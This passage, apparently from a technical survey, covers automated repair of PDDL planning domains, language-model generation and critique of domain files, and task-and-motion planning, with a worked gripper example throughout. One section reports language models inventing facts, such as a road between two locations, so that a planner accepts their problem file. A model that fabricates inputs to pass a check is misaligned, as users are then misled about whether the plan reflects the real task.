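Lin and colleagues prove that finding the smallest repair is NP-complete for models without variables. A program can check a proposed repair quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds the smallest one quickly in every case. An earlier paper had proved NP-completeness for working plans. Lin and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-complete with failing plans alone, by turning any hitting-set problem into a repair problem.

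The model in the proof has a single action, which has no preconditions and achieves the goal. Each set in the hitting-set problem has a corresponding starting state, where the members of that set are false and all other facts are true. The action should fail in each of these states, so the repair has to add a member of each set as a precondition. The shortest list of preconditions that blocks the action in all these states is therefore a smallest hitting set.

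For models with variables, the problem is at least as hard, and its exact complexity is open.

### How many errors the method repairs

To test the method, Lin and colleagues put random errors into 15 benchmark domains. They chose a fifth of each domain's actions and made each one too permissive, by deleting a precondition, deleting a delete effect or adding an add effect. They then chose a fifth again, possibly including some of the same actions, and made each too restrictive with the opposite errors. A planner had 15 minutes per problem to find plans that were valid in only one of the two versions of the domain, which served as the working and failing plans.

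The next table shows five of the 15 domains. Precision is the share of the proposed changes that corrected an error, and recall is the share of the errors that the changes corrected. The averages are calculated from the published figures for all 15.

| Domain | Working plans | Failing plans | Precision, both kinds of plan | Precision, working plans only | Recall, both kinds of plan | Recall, working plans only |
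|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GED | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Logistics (2000) | 28 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Tidybot | 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Woodworking (2008) | 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Average of 15 | | | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Failing plans improved recall in 14 domains and left it unchanged in one. Precision rose in five domains, stayed the same in three and fell in seven. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower precision to random choices by the program that computes hitting sets. In those seven domains, the failing plans also led to between one and a half times and twice as many proposed changes, so more of them could be wrong.

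Even with both kinds of plan, the repaired models contained more than half of the errors on average. In Tidybot, every proposed change was correct, but together they fixed only about one error in six. The program stops as soon as the model is consistent with the given plans, so errors that affect none of those plans remain.

Lin and colleagues also made three flawed domains by hand, modelled on problems in robotics. One is the gripper domain above. The other two are versions of Blocksworld:

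- In one version, three actions no longer require a block to be `clear`, which stands for whether the robot's hand can reach it without obstruction.
- In the other, `unstack` no longer requires an empty hand, and `stack` no longer makes the hand empty.

With both kinds of plan, the method corrected every error in all three domains. With only working plans, it found nothing to repair in the gripper domain or the version without `clear`, and it corrected 30% of the errors in the third domain.

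The program repaired almost all the domains with random errors within 100 seconds, and many in less than ten.

*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) presents the earlier method, which was designed only for working plans. It is faster because it never has to consider adding preconditions. In tests on 5,460 pairs of a flawed domain and a plan, it repaired all but one in under half a second. About 73% of its changes undid an injected error.

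Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026), in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, retested the 2023 method on 4,655 cases with a 60-second limit, and it solved all but 32. Their program has an on-off variable for every possible change and uses a constraint solver to look for a repair with no changes, then one, then two, and so on. It failed on only seven cases but was slower than the 2023 method on 88% of the cases. It also accepts working plans with gaps, such as "pick up some ball in room A", and handles these far better than earlier programs. It doesn't yet use failing plans.

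### Fewest changes and the right changes

A small repair preserves most of what the author wrote, and a program can easily compare repairs by size. But Bercher and colleagues point out that minimising the number of changes may not lead to the best model. An author who misunderstands when a gripper counts as free can get several lines wrong, and a one-line repair may fit the available plans while leaving the others wrong. Comparing all the plans that two repaired models allow would be more informative but can be very hard to compute.

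For these reasons, the 2023 paper presents the program's output as suggestions. Lin and colleagues note that they could calculate the 73% figure only because they had planted the errors themselves. A modeller who doesn't know what is wrong can judge whether a proposed change looks sensible, but can't measure whether it is correct. Lin and colleagues plan a tool that lets the modeller reject implausible changes and then searches again without them.

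A person would probably reject "driving to another room frees the gripper" immediately. Some researchers have used language models to make the same kind of judgement.

### Repairing a problem that has no plan

Sometimes the only evidence of an error is that the planner finds no plan for a problem that should have one. The repair program then has no working plan to guide the repair, and Bercher and colleagues describe this repair problem as PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself.

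One approach assumes that the actions are correct and looks for the error in the initial state. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) developed it for a household robot whose cameras sometimes missed an object on a table. An "excuse" is a change to the initial state that would make the problem solvable, such as unlocking the kitchen door. An excuse must not change any fact that could contribute to the goal, since otherwise the program could declare the goal already achieved.

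In one example, a robot has to enter room 1. Rooms 1 and 2 are both locked, and each room's key is inside the other. Unlocking room 1 would solve the problem, but so would unlocking room 2, because the robot could then fetch the key to room 1. Göbelbecker and colleagues prefer the second excuse because it also explains how the robot could unlock room 1 itself.

Changing the initial state doesn't correct an error in an action. The over-cautious `move` requires a free gripper, so the robot can't carry a ball to room B from any starting position. *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bartending domain in which the action for cleaning a glass lacks the effect that the glass is clean. Declaring the glass clean in the initial state helps only until somebody uses it.

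Gragera and colleagues let the planner repair actions while it plans. After each action, the planner can add a missing effect to that action at a cost, so the lowest-cost plan contains both a way to the goal and the repairs it needs. The first new effect on an action costs 30, or 50 if the action already deletes that kind of fact. Each use of a repaired action costs 5, and adding a goal fact directly costs 150.

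Suppose the faulty model omits `free` from the effects of `drop`. The planner can add the effect to `drop` or to `move`. The seven-step plan uses `drop` twice, so the first repair costs 30 + 2 × 5 = 40. It uses `move` three times, so the second costs 30 + 3 × 5 = 45. The lowest-cost repair is correct here only because the plan uses `drop` less often than `move`.

With the same weights, the program repairs the over-cautious `move` incorrectly. It can't remove the extra precondition because it can only add effects. The solution with the lowest total weight, 50 + 5 = 55, makes `move` put the robot back in the room it has just left. After one drive from A to B, the robot is in both rooms, so it can pick up each ball in A and drop it in B without moving again. The repaired model has a plan, but its error is now permissive instead of restrictive.

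Gragera and colleagues tested their method on 278 unsolvable problems from seven domains, each with one to four missing effects. With a planner that looks for good plans but doesn't guarantee optimal ones, the method solved about 90% of the problems within 30 minutes, and about two-thirds of those in less than three seconds. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, it solved 55%.

The repairs were nearly all correct in some domains, such as Satellite with the optimal planner, but mostly wrong in Goldminer. Each Goldminer problem has a single goal, and the smallest repair was to add that goal as an effect of some action, even if several other effects were missing. The paper warns that a repair based on one problem may not generalise to others.

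Other tools help the modeller find the error without repairing it. Bercher and colleagues describe D3WA+, a tool for modelling dialogues, which simplifies an unsolvable problem as far as possible while keeping it unsolvable. In the gripper domain with the over-cautious `move`, the problem still has no plan if we leave out ball 2, but it has one if we leave out `free`. The modeller therefore needs to look only at one ball and the rules about `free`.

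### Finding failing plans before anything has failed

In the experiments with random errors, the failing plans came from comparing the flawed domain with the correct one, which a modeller who needs to repair a domain doesn't have. Instead, somebody can read the planner's plans and mark the first impossible step, which is easy when a plan drops a ball in a room the robot never enters. Lin and colleagues suggest that in robotics a motion planner, a program that works out how the robot's arm can move, could identify the step that fails.

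A simulator can supply many examples of failed plans. Bercher and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Sarath Sreedharan and Michael Katz that starts from an optimistic model, which accepts every plan that works in the simulator and possibly many others. A planner generates several different plans, and the simulator tests them. When a plan fails, the method adds a precondition or removes an effect, keeping the model consistent with all the failures and successes so far.

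An optimistic gripper model might have no preconditions. Its shortest plan is then drop(ball1, B), drop(ball2, B), and the simulator rejects the first step. Three conditions were false when it did so, and any of them could be the missing precondition of `drop`. The robot might need to be holding the ball, the robot might need to be in the room, or the ball might need to be on the room's floor. A successful drop in the simulator rules out the last candidate, because the ball wasn't on the floor just before that drop.

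The method can find only the errors that the simulator exposes. If the simulated gripper can lift a wet ball, the plan succeeds and the model doesn't change.

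## Can language models write domain models that deserve trust?

A repair program needs an existing domain file. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models to write domain files from descriptions in ordinary prose.

Usually the language model translates the description into PDDL, a planner searches for a plan, and a validator such as VAL checks the plan. This division makes sense because a language model that writes a long plan directly often includes impossible steps, while a planner's steps follow from the PDDL file. LLM+P, from 2023, had the language model write only the problem file and needed a person to supply the domain. Another system from that year had the model write the domain too, but relied partly on people to correct it. Several newer systems need neither a supplied domain nor human correction.

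### A validator that reads the generated file

Suppose somebody gives a language model this description: "A robot with one gripper carries balls between rooms. Picking up a ball occupies the gripper, and putting the ball down frees it." The language model returns a domain that matches the correct one except for `pick`:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b - ball ?x - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?b ?x) (robot-at ?x))
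  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (at ?b ?x)) (not (free))))
```

The domain model includes the effect on `free` because the description mentions it, but omits the precondition `(free)` because the description only implies it. For two balls, the planner returns a five-step plan in which the robot picks up both balls before it moves, and VAL accepts it.

The validator can't catch a mistake in the domain file, whether a person or a language model wrote it. But when a language model wrote it, a user could easily take "plan valid" as confirmation that the model translated the description correctly, even though the validator doesn't check the file against the description.

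If the language model also writes the problem file, it can get the starting state and the goal wrong. For example, if it leaves ball 2 out of the goal, the planner returns a valid three-step plan that moves only ball 1.

A current language model would probably write the real gripper domain correctly, since *ALPSBench* notes that chatbots often reproduce it from memory. The example represents domains that aren't widely available online.

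### What the scores miss

Researchers score generated files in several ways, and the faulty gripper domain does well on most of them.

The simplest scores are the share of files that a parser accepts and the share for which a planner finds a plan, but the faulty domain passes both checks.

Other scores compare the generated file with a reference domain that a person has written. In 2024 James Oswald and other researchers proposed the action reconstruction error, which compares the predicates in each generated action with those in the reference. More recent benchmarks use a similar score called F1, which combines precision and recall:

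$F_1 = \dfrac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$

The generated `pick` has two of the three correct preconditions and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8. The other two actions score 1, which gives an average of 0.93 for preconditions, and the effects score 1.00. Adding `(not (free))` to the preconditions of `drop` in the correct domain is harmless, because the gripper is never free while it holds a ball, but the resulting domain gets the same scores. The scores therefore don't distinguish this addition from the omission in `pick`, which makes every two-ball job fail.

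The 2024 paper also proposed checking plans in both directions. A planner generates plans in each domain, and a validator checks them in the other. In the original version, the two domains count as equivalent only if every plan passes. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, turned this into a percentage. If $p$ is the share of the reference domain's plans that are valid in the generated domain, and $p'$ is the share of the generated domain's plans that are valid in the reference, the score is

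$\frac{1}{2}(p + p')$.

Suppose the planner lists the eight shortest two-ball plans in each domain. The reference domain's eight plans are all valid in the faulty domain, so $p = 1$. None of the faulty domain's eight plans is valid in the reference, so $p' = 0$ and the score is 50%. A domain can therefore score 50% even though every plan a user would likely get from it fails. The score also depends on the choice of test problems. With one ball, the missing precondition makes no difference and the score is 100%.

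Planetarium, a benchmark from 2024, tests problem files instead of domain files. It turns each file into a graph of its objects and facts, fills in goal facts that the author left implicit, and checks whether the generated graph matches the reference. This catches the goal that omits ball 2, and it doesn't penalise a file for using different names for the balls. But it works for only three domains and takes the domain file as given.

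| Score | Result for the faulty gripper domain |
|---|---|
| The parser accepts the file | yes |
| The planner finds a plan | yes |
| F1 for preconditions and effects | 0.93 and 1.00 |
| Plan agreement, one ball | 100% |
| Plan agreement, two balls, eight shortest plans | 50% |
| Problem file matches the reference | yes, if the language model wrote that file correctly |
| The plan works in a separate simulator | no, it stops at step 2 |

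### How close generated domains come to a reference

Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, tested nine language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on about 100 domains. When the language models wrote the whole domain at once, a parser accepted 32% of the files. After up to three rounds of feedback from the parser's error messages, it accepted 87%. Writing one action at a time raised these figures to 65% and 93%.

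The corrected files still differed from the reference domains. In the version that wrote one action at a time, the average F1 was 70 out of 100 for effects and 64 for preconditions. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that prose tends to state effects and leave preconditions implicit, as in the gripper description above. Missing preconditions are worrying for plan certificates because they are permissive errors.

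*ALPSBench* tested nine language models on its 24 new domains: o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-5-mini, two sizes of gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Mixtral. Each received descriptions of the domain and its predicates and had to write the actions. When the language models could revise their earlier actions, a parser accepted 94% of the files for the easy domains, 89% for the medium ones and 71% for the hard ones.

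For the 16 easy and medium domains, the benchmark checked whether plans from the generated domain were valid in the reference domain and vice versa, using up to 100 plans for each of two problems. The best model, gpt-5-mini, produced equivalent domains in 5 of the 16 cases. For the eight hard domains, the benchmark used four problems each and checked only one plan in each direction. The best language model there, the larger gpt-oss, produced mutually valid plans for 11 of the 32 problems. Across all the language models, the most common discrepancy was that the generated domain was too permissive.

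All nine date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger language models have appeared since, so these figures are probably too low for current ones. The direction of the errors seems more likely to last, because it comes partly from what people leave out of their descriptions.

The language models also did about as well when given only an action's name and parameters as when given a one-sentence summary of what the action does. They evidently fill in a lot from names such as `light-fire`. This helps when the robot does what the names suggest, but they can't tell from the name `pick` that a particular gripper drops wet balls.

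In the second part of the benchmark, the language models had to find errors planted in correct actions. In yes-or-no questions, they detected added predicates with 83% accuracy and missing ones with 70.5%. They named the added predicate correctly 55% of the time and the missing one 44.5%, though in multiple-choice questions they were better at naming the missing one. In the yes-or-no questions where nothing was wrong, they still reported an error in 189 of 648 cases. A person who relied on their advice would often add a precondition that the action doesn't need.

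### Which feedback reveals which errors

Most current systems let the language model revise its file after feedback. The table shows what feedback each source would give on two faulty gripper domains, the generated one above and the one whose `move` requires a free gripper.

| Source of feedback | `pick` lacks `free` (permissive) | `move` requires `free` (restrictive) |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | nothing | nothing |
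| Planner | nothing, since it finds a plan | no plan exists |
| Validator, given the planner's own plan | nothing | has no plan to check |
| A plan known to work | nothing, since the plan is valid | the plan stops at step 2 |
| A plan known to fail | the domain accepts it | nothing |
| Trial run on a robot or simulator | the plan stops at step 2 | has no plan to run |

A program can supply the first three kinds of feedback automatically, but none of them reveals the permissive error. Finding that error requires a failed plan or a trial run, both of which come from outside the generated file.

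Feedback from the planner can even introduce permissive errors. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, had language models write problem files for 13 known domains. If a file didn't parse or the planner found no plan, the language model got the diagnostics and tried again, up to five times, stopping as soon as the file had a plan. In one typical failure, a delivery problem lacks the fact that two locations are connected, and the language model adds it. This is correct if the description mentions the road, but the planner also finds a plan if the language model invented it.

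The same can happen with a domain file. For example, Gragera and colleagues' method would add a wrong effect to the over-cautious `move`, which would make the problem solvable but the domain too permissive.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came from training the language models on examples, not from the planner's diagnostics. For Llama 3.1-8B, training raised the share of parseable files with a plan from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the diagnostics raised it to 80.7%. The results were similar for two of the other three language models, all of which were small. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, training worsened the results, and the diagnostics only offset that decline.

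### Language models as critics

Some systems use a language model to look for errors that the parser and planner miss. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepted a problem file only if it parsed, fitted the given domain, had a plan that VAL accepted, and passed a language model's check against the description. The system used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the files and to check them against the description.

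On 60 Planetarium problems, with one worked example in the prompt, the system accepted 58% of the files. About a third of the accepted files didn't match the reference. On 60 problems with durations or numerical quantities, the system accepted 73% of the files, but only 7% matched.

A file can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the description, so Rosa and colleagues also checked 24 outputs by hand:

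| | Faithful to the description | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic was right in 13 of the 24 cases, barely better than chance. The sample is small and GPT-4.1-mini is now an old model, but Rosa and colleagues report the same broad pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Those models often produced files that the system accepted, but the files matched the references less reliably.

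A critic did much better in *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026). The system writes both PDDL files and decides when to run the parser, the planner or the critic. The critic sees the description and the plan but not the PDDL, so it judges whether the steps make sense instead of whether the code looks right. A separate simulator, which the system can't use while it writes, then runs the final plan.

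They tested it on 106 problems from four domains, mainly with DeepSeek v4 Flash:

| System | Plan works | Plan fails | No plan or unusable file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95 | 9 | 2 |
| Without the critic | 73 | 28 | 5 |

For every failed plan in the table, the planner had solved the generated problem. Without the critic, 28 of 101 plans failed, compared with 9 of 104 with it. One or two of these failures may instead come from the step in which a language model translates the plan into the simulator's actions.

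Most of the difference came from a new domain in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs. The domain's description doesn't mention that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another one. The language model often left this condition out, and the planner then produced plans that violated it. The critic could recognise that such a step was physically impossible, and the number of working plans rose from 12 to 28 out of 30. In the Tower of Hanoi domain, however, the number fell from 17 to 15 out of 20 with the critic.

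These figures come from a single run per problem, and three of the four domains are well known. The result also depends heavily on the language model. With Gemma 4 31b, 65 plans worked and 31 failed, and with Llama 4 Scout none worked. I think the critic's success on the rings is encouraging, but it relied on common knowledge about stacked objects. A critic given only the description could not detect that a particular warehouse floor is sticky.

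Laule and colleagues also asked DeepSeek v4 Flash to write plans directly, without PDDL. It solved 79 problems, more than either of two earlier systems that wrote PDDL, but failed on problems with over 100 objects. A user therefore can't assume that a plan is more likely to work just because it comes with a domain file and a validator's approval.

### Feedback from known plans

Oswald and colleagues gave their system evidence from outside the generated domain. They used two kinds:

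- **Plans that work in the reference domain.** If VAL rejects one of them in the generated domain, the language model gets the error message.
- **Landmarks.** A landmark here is a set of actions such that every correct plan includes at least one of them. If the generated domain's plans skip a landmark, the language model gets a message about it.

Working plans reveal only restrictive errors, but landmarks can reveal permissive ones. In the two-ball problem, every correct plan includes a drive from room B back to room A to fetch the other ball. The five-step plan lacks this drive, so a landmark check on it exposes the faulty `pick`. The check ignores when an action occurs, so it would pass a six-step plan in which the robot drops both balls in room B and then drives back to room A.

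At each step, the system can try several messages and keep the resulting domains. It then continues from the most promising one, judged by how many known plans the domain rejects and how many revisions it has already had. Oswald and colleagues compared this search with giving one randomly chosen message at a time. They tested three language models on eight domains, with 20 trials per domain:

| Language model | Plan agreement, no feedback | Plan agreement, both kinds with search | Perfect scores, no feedback | Perfect scores, both kinds with search |
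|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 44% | 48% | 13 of 160 | 18 of 160 |
| gpt-5-nano | 46% | 66% | 30 of 160 | 43 of 160 |
| gpt-5-mini | 54% | 71% | 17 of 160 | 34 of 160 |

With both kinds of feedback and search, gpt-5-mini reached a perfect score at least once in every domain, but in only about a fifth of its trials. Someone without a reference domain couldn't tell which trials those were. Random messages sometimes did better than search, and no single kind of feedback was best in every domain.

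The feedback came from the reference domain, which a real user wouldn't have. A warehouse manager could still supply some of it, such as a few jobs the robot has completed or the fact that it must drive back at least once to fetch a second ball. Oswald and colleagues consider landmarks promising for people who don't know PDDL, since they often helped as much as complete plans.

### Repair by a language model alone

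Language models can also correct domains written by others. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* compared 15 language models with Lin and colleagues' hitting-set method on 12 of the benchmark domains with random errors. In one version, the models received only the faulty domain and had to infer from the names what each action should require. In another, they also received the working and failing plans.

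| Method | Agreement with the true corrections (F1) | Test plans that come out right |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting sets | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, domain only | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, domain and plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The hitting-set method satisfies every test plan by design but does not use the meanings of the names. A language model can use them, but it may propose repairs that contradict the evidence it was given. In the Thoughtful domain, both language models in the table satisfied only 6% of the test plans.

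Language models have improved quickly. With default settings and no plans, the best language model tested from 2025 scored 0.53, and the best from 2026 scored 0.85. Some of this gain may come from memorization, since the original domains are public, and the paper recommends tests on unpublished ones. The only proprietary language model it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so it doesn't show what the strongest current ones can do.

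The paper recommends combining the two methods, with a language model ranking plausible repairs and a symbolic program ensuring that every test plan gives the correct result. Nobody had built such a system at the time. Only the language model, by interpreting the names, could find an error that none of the test plans exposes.

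## What separates a symbolic plan from what a robot can do?

Even the correct `pick` in the gripper domain has only three preconditions, and none concerns the angles, distances or forces involved in lifting a ball.

### One pick, step by step

Suppose the robot has wheels, an arm with seven joints and a gripper with two fingers, and the next step of the plan is pick(ball1, A). The robot's software turns this step into motion in roughly six stages, and each stage can fail even when all three preconditions are true.

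| Stage | What the software needs | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the ball | its position in the room | A chair hides the ball, or the camera misjudges the distance. |
| Choose a grasp | where the fingers will touch the ball | The ball is too wide, or a wall leaves no room for a finger. |
| Solve for arm angles | joint angles that put the hand at the grasp | The ball is out of reach from where the robot stands. |
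| Find a path | a motion to those angles without a collision | Ball 2 is in the way. |
| Close the gripper | enough force to hold the ball | The ball is wet, or it rolls away. |
| Confirm the hold | a sensor reading | The sensor reports a hold although the ball has slipped out. |

*Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a survey by Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), gives exact mathematical forms for the third and fourth stages. Putting the hand at a given position and orientation imposes six constraints on the arm, three for position and three for orientation. An arm with $d$ joints therefore has a $(d-6)$-dimensional set of solutions. A seven-joint arm can usually move its elbow along a curve while the hand stays still, but a six-joint arm has only isolated solutions. If every solution would bend a joint too far, the arm can't make that grasp.

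A path is a continuous function $\tau$ from the interval $[0, 1]$ to arm configurations. It has to start at the current configuration, end at the grasp and avoid collisions at every point in between. Software usually checks only a finite number of these points. If it checks every two centimetres, it can miss a collision between a fingertip one centimetre wide and a thin cable.

The choice of grasp also matters after the pick. Suppose the robot has to put the ball into a low slot in a shelf, where the hand fits only from the side. If it picked up the ball from above, it has to put the ball down and grasp it again first. The fact `holding(ball1)` is the same whether the robot grasped the ball from above or from the side.

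### Abstract plans without a concrete version

Planning researchers met a similar problem with methods that plan with simplified actions and then fill in the details. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, named the condition under which this is safe. A hierarchy of models has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract solution can be refined into one. A planner can then commit to the first abstract plan it finds. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call this a strong requirement that practical problems often fail to meet. In their experiments, abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans had a detailed version, and sometimes slowed it down when they didn't.

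Shakey's software relied on every symbolic plan having motions that could carry it out. According to Garrett and colleagues, it planned which rooms to visit and then looked for motions, and it could not find another plan if the motions were impossible. In their everyday examples of how this fails, three objects may not fit into the box that the plan assigns them to, or a kettle may occupy the burner where the robot has to put a pot.

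In the gripper domain, suppose ten balls lie one behind another in a narrow alcove in room A, and the arm can reach only the front one. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ shortest plans for carrying them all to room B, one for each order of the balls. All are valid in the model, but the robot can carry out only one. A program that tried the orders at random, without repeating any, would need about 1.8 million attempts on average.

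A different difficulty arises if there are only two balls, ball 1 is at the back, and the goal is just to bring ball 1 to room B. The quickest working plan has five steps:

1. pick(ball2, A)
2. drop(ball2, A), somewhere out of the way
3. pick(ball1, A)
4. move(A, B)
5. drop(ball1, B)

In the model, steps 1 and 2 cancel out, because ball 2 is in room A before and after them. Most planners discard sequences that return to an earlier state, so they would never produce this plan. They could still find a seven-step plan that carries ball 2 to room B as well. But if the building had only one room and the goal were to hold ball 1, no such alternative would exist.

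### What a PDDL file can't express without geometry

In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016) examined what happens to planning languages such as STRIPS and PDDL when an author leaves out details. Their first example is Blocksworld, where picking up a block requires only an empty hand and nothing on top of the block. They point out that a real arm may have no free path to the block, so the standard description would be accurate only if the robot were infinitely tall, or hung from an infinitely high ceiling, and lifted blocks with suction or a magnet.

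An abstraction is Markovian if the result of an action in a model state never depends on how the robot got there. The abstraction in the alcove example is not Markovian, because picking up ball 1 fails before step 1 of the five-step plan and works after step 2, even though the model state is the same at both points.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that a model stays deterministic and Markovian if it leaves out a fact that no action depends on. The model can therefore omit the colour of the balls. The theorem doesn't cover omitting whether one ball obstructs another, because that is a precondition of a real pick.

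An author who adds a fact `obstructs(ball2, ball1)` then has to write down when `drop` makes it true. This depends on exactly where the robot puts the ball, which the model doesn't record. There are four options:

| Effect of `drop` on obstruction | Consequence |
|---|---|
| None | The model accepts plans in which a dropped ball blocks the next pick. |
| It may obstruct any ball, and the plan has to work either way | The planner may find no guaranteed plan, because every drop might block something. |
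| It may obstruct any ball, and the robot chooses which outcome occurs | This is accurate if someone works out in advance which outcomes are possible at each place. |
| It may obstruct some balls, and another program will work out which | The model is incomplete but makes no false claim. |

The third option is "angelic" nondeterminism, a term from earlier work on hierarchical planning. It suits robots because they choose where to put things. But working out the possible outcomes for every position and orientation of every object is usually infeasible, so Srivastava and colleagues propose the fourth option, an annotation that marks an effect as undetermined. PDDL has no such annotation, and a validator that ignored it would in effect be using the first option.

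### Letting geometry correct the plan

Task and motion planning combines symbolic actions with the geometry and motion of a robot. One approach is to find a symbolic plan, look for grasps and paths that carry it out, and go back to the symbolic planner if there are none. Srivastava and colleagues recommend that the geometric program also return the reason for a failure as a new constraint for the symbolic planner.

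In the alcove with ten balls, the path planner might report that ball 7 is behind ball 3. The symbolic planner then considers only orders in which ball 3 leaves before ball 7. Each failure adds a constraint on a new pair of balls, and there are only 45 pairs, so the robot has a working order after at most 45 failures instead of 1.8 million. This limit depends on the path planner correctly identifying a ball that is in the way.

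The constraint should also be as small as possible. Garrett and colleagues give the example of an object on a shelf that the robot can't reach. If the program reports only that the whole plan failed, the planner may propose a slightly different plan that needs the same object. If the program identifies the unreachable position, the planner can discard every plan that picks the object up from that position.

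A second approach is to generate the geometric values first and give them to the symbolic planner as objects. In this style, `pick` looks something like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b - ball ?p - pose ?g - grasp ?q - conf)
  :precondition (and (at-pose ?b ?p) (at-conf ?q) (free)
                     (kin ?b ?q ?p ?g))
  :effect (and (holding ?b ?g) (not (at-pose ?b ?p)) (not (free))))
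```

A pose is an exact position and orientation, and a "conf" is a configuration of the robot. A program draws random grasps for each ball, solves for arm angles that reach them, and adds a `kin` fact for each combination that works. Because `holding` now includes the grasp, holding a ball from above and holding it from the side are different facts in the model. If the planner finds no plan, the program draws more samples and the planner runs again. *PDDLStream* (2018) adds such sampling procedures to a planning language and solves each problem as a series of ordinary, finite PDDL problems.

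A position drawn at random from the whole room has zero probability of lying exactly on the floor, so the sampler has to draw from the floor itself.

Other planners interleave the two searches and call a collision checker whenever the symbolic planner considers a move. These calls take a lot of computation. *Accelerating Integrated Task and Motion Planning with Neural Feasibility Checking* (2022) identifies the motion planner as the bottleneck, because it has to check so many candidate plans, and uses a neural network to judge feasibility more quickly. Wrongly rejecting a plan can hide the only solution, whereas wrongly accepting one just wastes time if the motion planner still checks the final plan. *A Survey of Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning* (2024) reports that classical methods that treat the whole problem as numerical optimisation are limited in scale.

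### What the combined planner guarantees

A task and motion planner returns a plan with a grasp, arm angles and a path for each step. A separate program can check all of these, so the certificate covers much more than the symbolic one. It still holds only if the model is accurate, and the model now includes shapes and positions. The class of problems that Garrett and colleagues survey assumes that actions have a single outcome, that the robot knows the complete state of the world, and that every object consists of rigid parts of known shape. These assumptions leave out cases such as a wet ball that may slip from the gripper.

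The camera's estimate of a position can also be slightly wrong. Suppose the fingers open to 8 cm and the ball is 7 cm wide, which leaves 5 mm on each side. If the camera's error along the direction the fingers open is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 mm, it exceeds the gap about 10% of the time, and a finger touches the ball on the way down. With a standard deviation of 2 mm, the chance is about 1%. A checker that has only the camera's estimate approves the grasp in every case.

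Many sampling methods are also probabilistically complete, meaning that if a solution exists, the probability of not finding it approaches zero as running time grows. The proofs assume that the solution leaves some room for error. For some methods, researchers have also proved that the cost of the best plan found approaches the optimum, as in *Pushing the Boundaries of Asymptotic Optimality in Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (2019).

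Neither guarantee helps when the planner finds nothing. If a random sample solves the problem with probability $v$, then $N$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1-v)^N$. For $v = 0.001$, 5,000 samples all miss less than 1% of the time, but for $v = 0.000001$ they all miss 99.5% of the time. Since nobody knows $v$ in advance, a failed search doesn't show whether a gap is narrow or blocked. Exact algorithms can prove a motion impossible, but most practical planners don't use them. A sampling planner therefore provides plan certificates but no unsolvability certificates.

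### Which facts a model needs

To find which facts would be enough as preconditions, *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) starts from the robot's skills instead of the model author's vocabulary. Each skill $o$ has a set $I_o$ of world states in which it works, and for any set $Z$ of starting states, $Im(Z, o)$ is the set of states in which it can end.

Let $Z_0$ be the set of possible starting states, and for a plan $o_1, \dots, o_n$ let $Z_i = Im(Z_{i-1}, o_i)$. The robot can certainly carry out the plan if and only if

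$Z_{i-1} \subseteq I_{o_i}$ for every step $i$.

A vocabulary is therefore sufficient if it can describe these sets and the operations on them. Konidaris and colleagues showed in an earlier paper that symbols for the preconditions and effects of the robot's skills are also necessary. Without a symbol for $I_{pick}$, two states can have the same description even though the pick works in only one of them, as with the ball wedged in a corner.

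For example, suppose `drop` can leave a ball anywhere within a metre of the wall, and `pick` works only if the ball is at least 10 cm from the wall. The set of states after a drop is not a subset of $I_{pick}$, so a plan that drops a ball and picks it up again fails the test, even though the plan is valid in the gripper domain.

A plan that usually works may still be useful, so Konidaris and colleagues also developed a probabilistic version, in which symbols stand for probability distributions over states. This version determines which symbols are sufficient to compute a plan's chance of success. If the ball is equally likely to end up anywhere in the strip, the pick works 90% of the time. A job that needs five such picks, each after a separate drop, then succeeds about 59% of the time.

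The right vocabulary depends on the robot. A suction gripper that can lift a ball right next to a wall doesn't need the 10 cm condition, so a domain file that is adequate for one robot can be too permissive or too restrictive for another in the same room. The proofs also assume that the sets are exact, but a robot that learns them by trying its skills gets only estimates, which are least reliable near the edges of a set and in places the robot hasn't tried.

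### Where plans fail on real tasks

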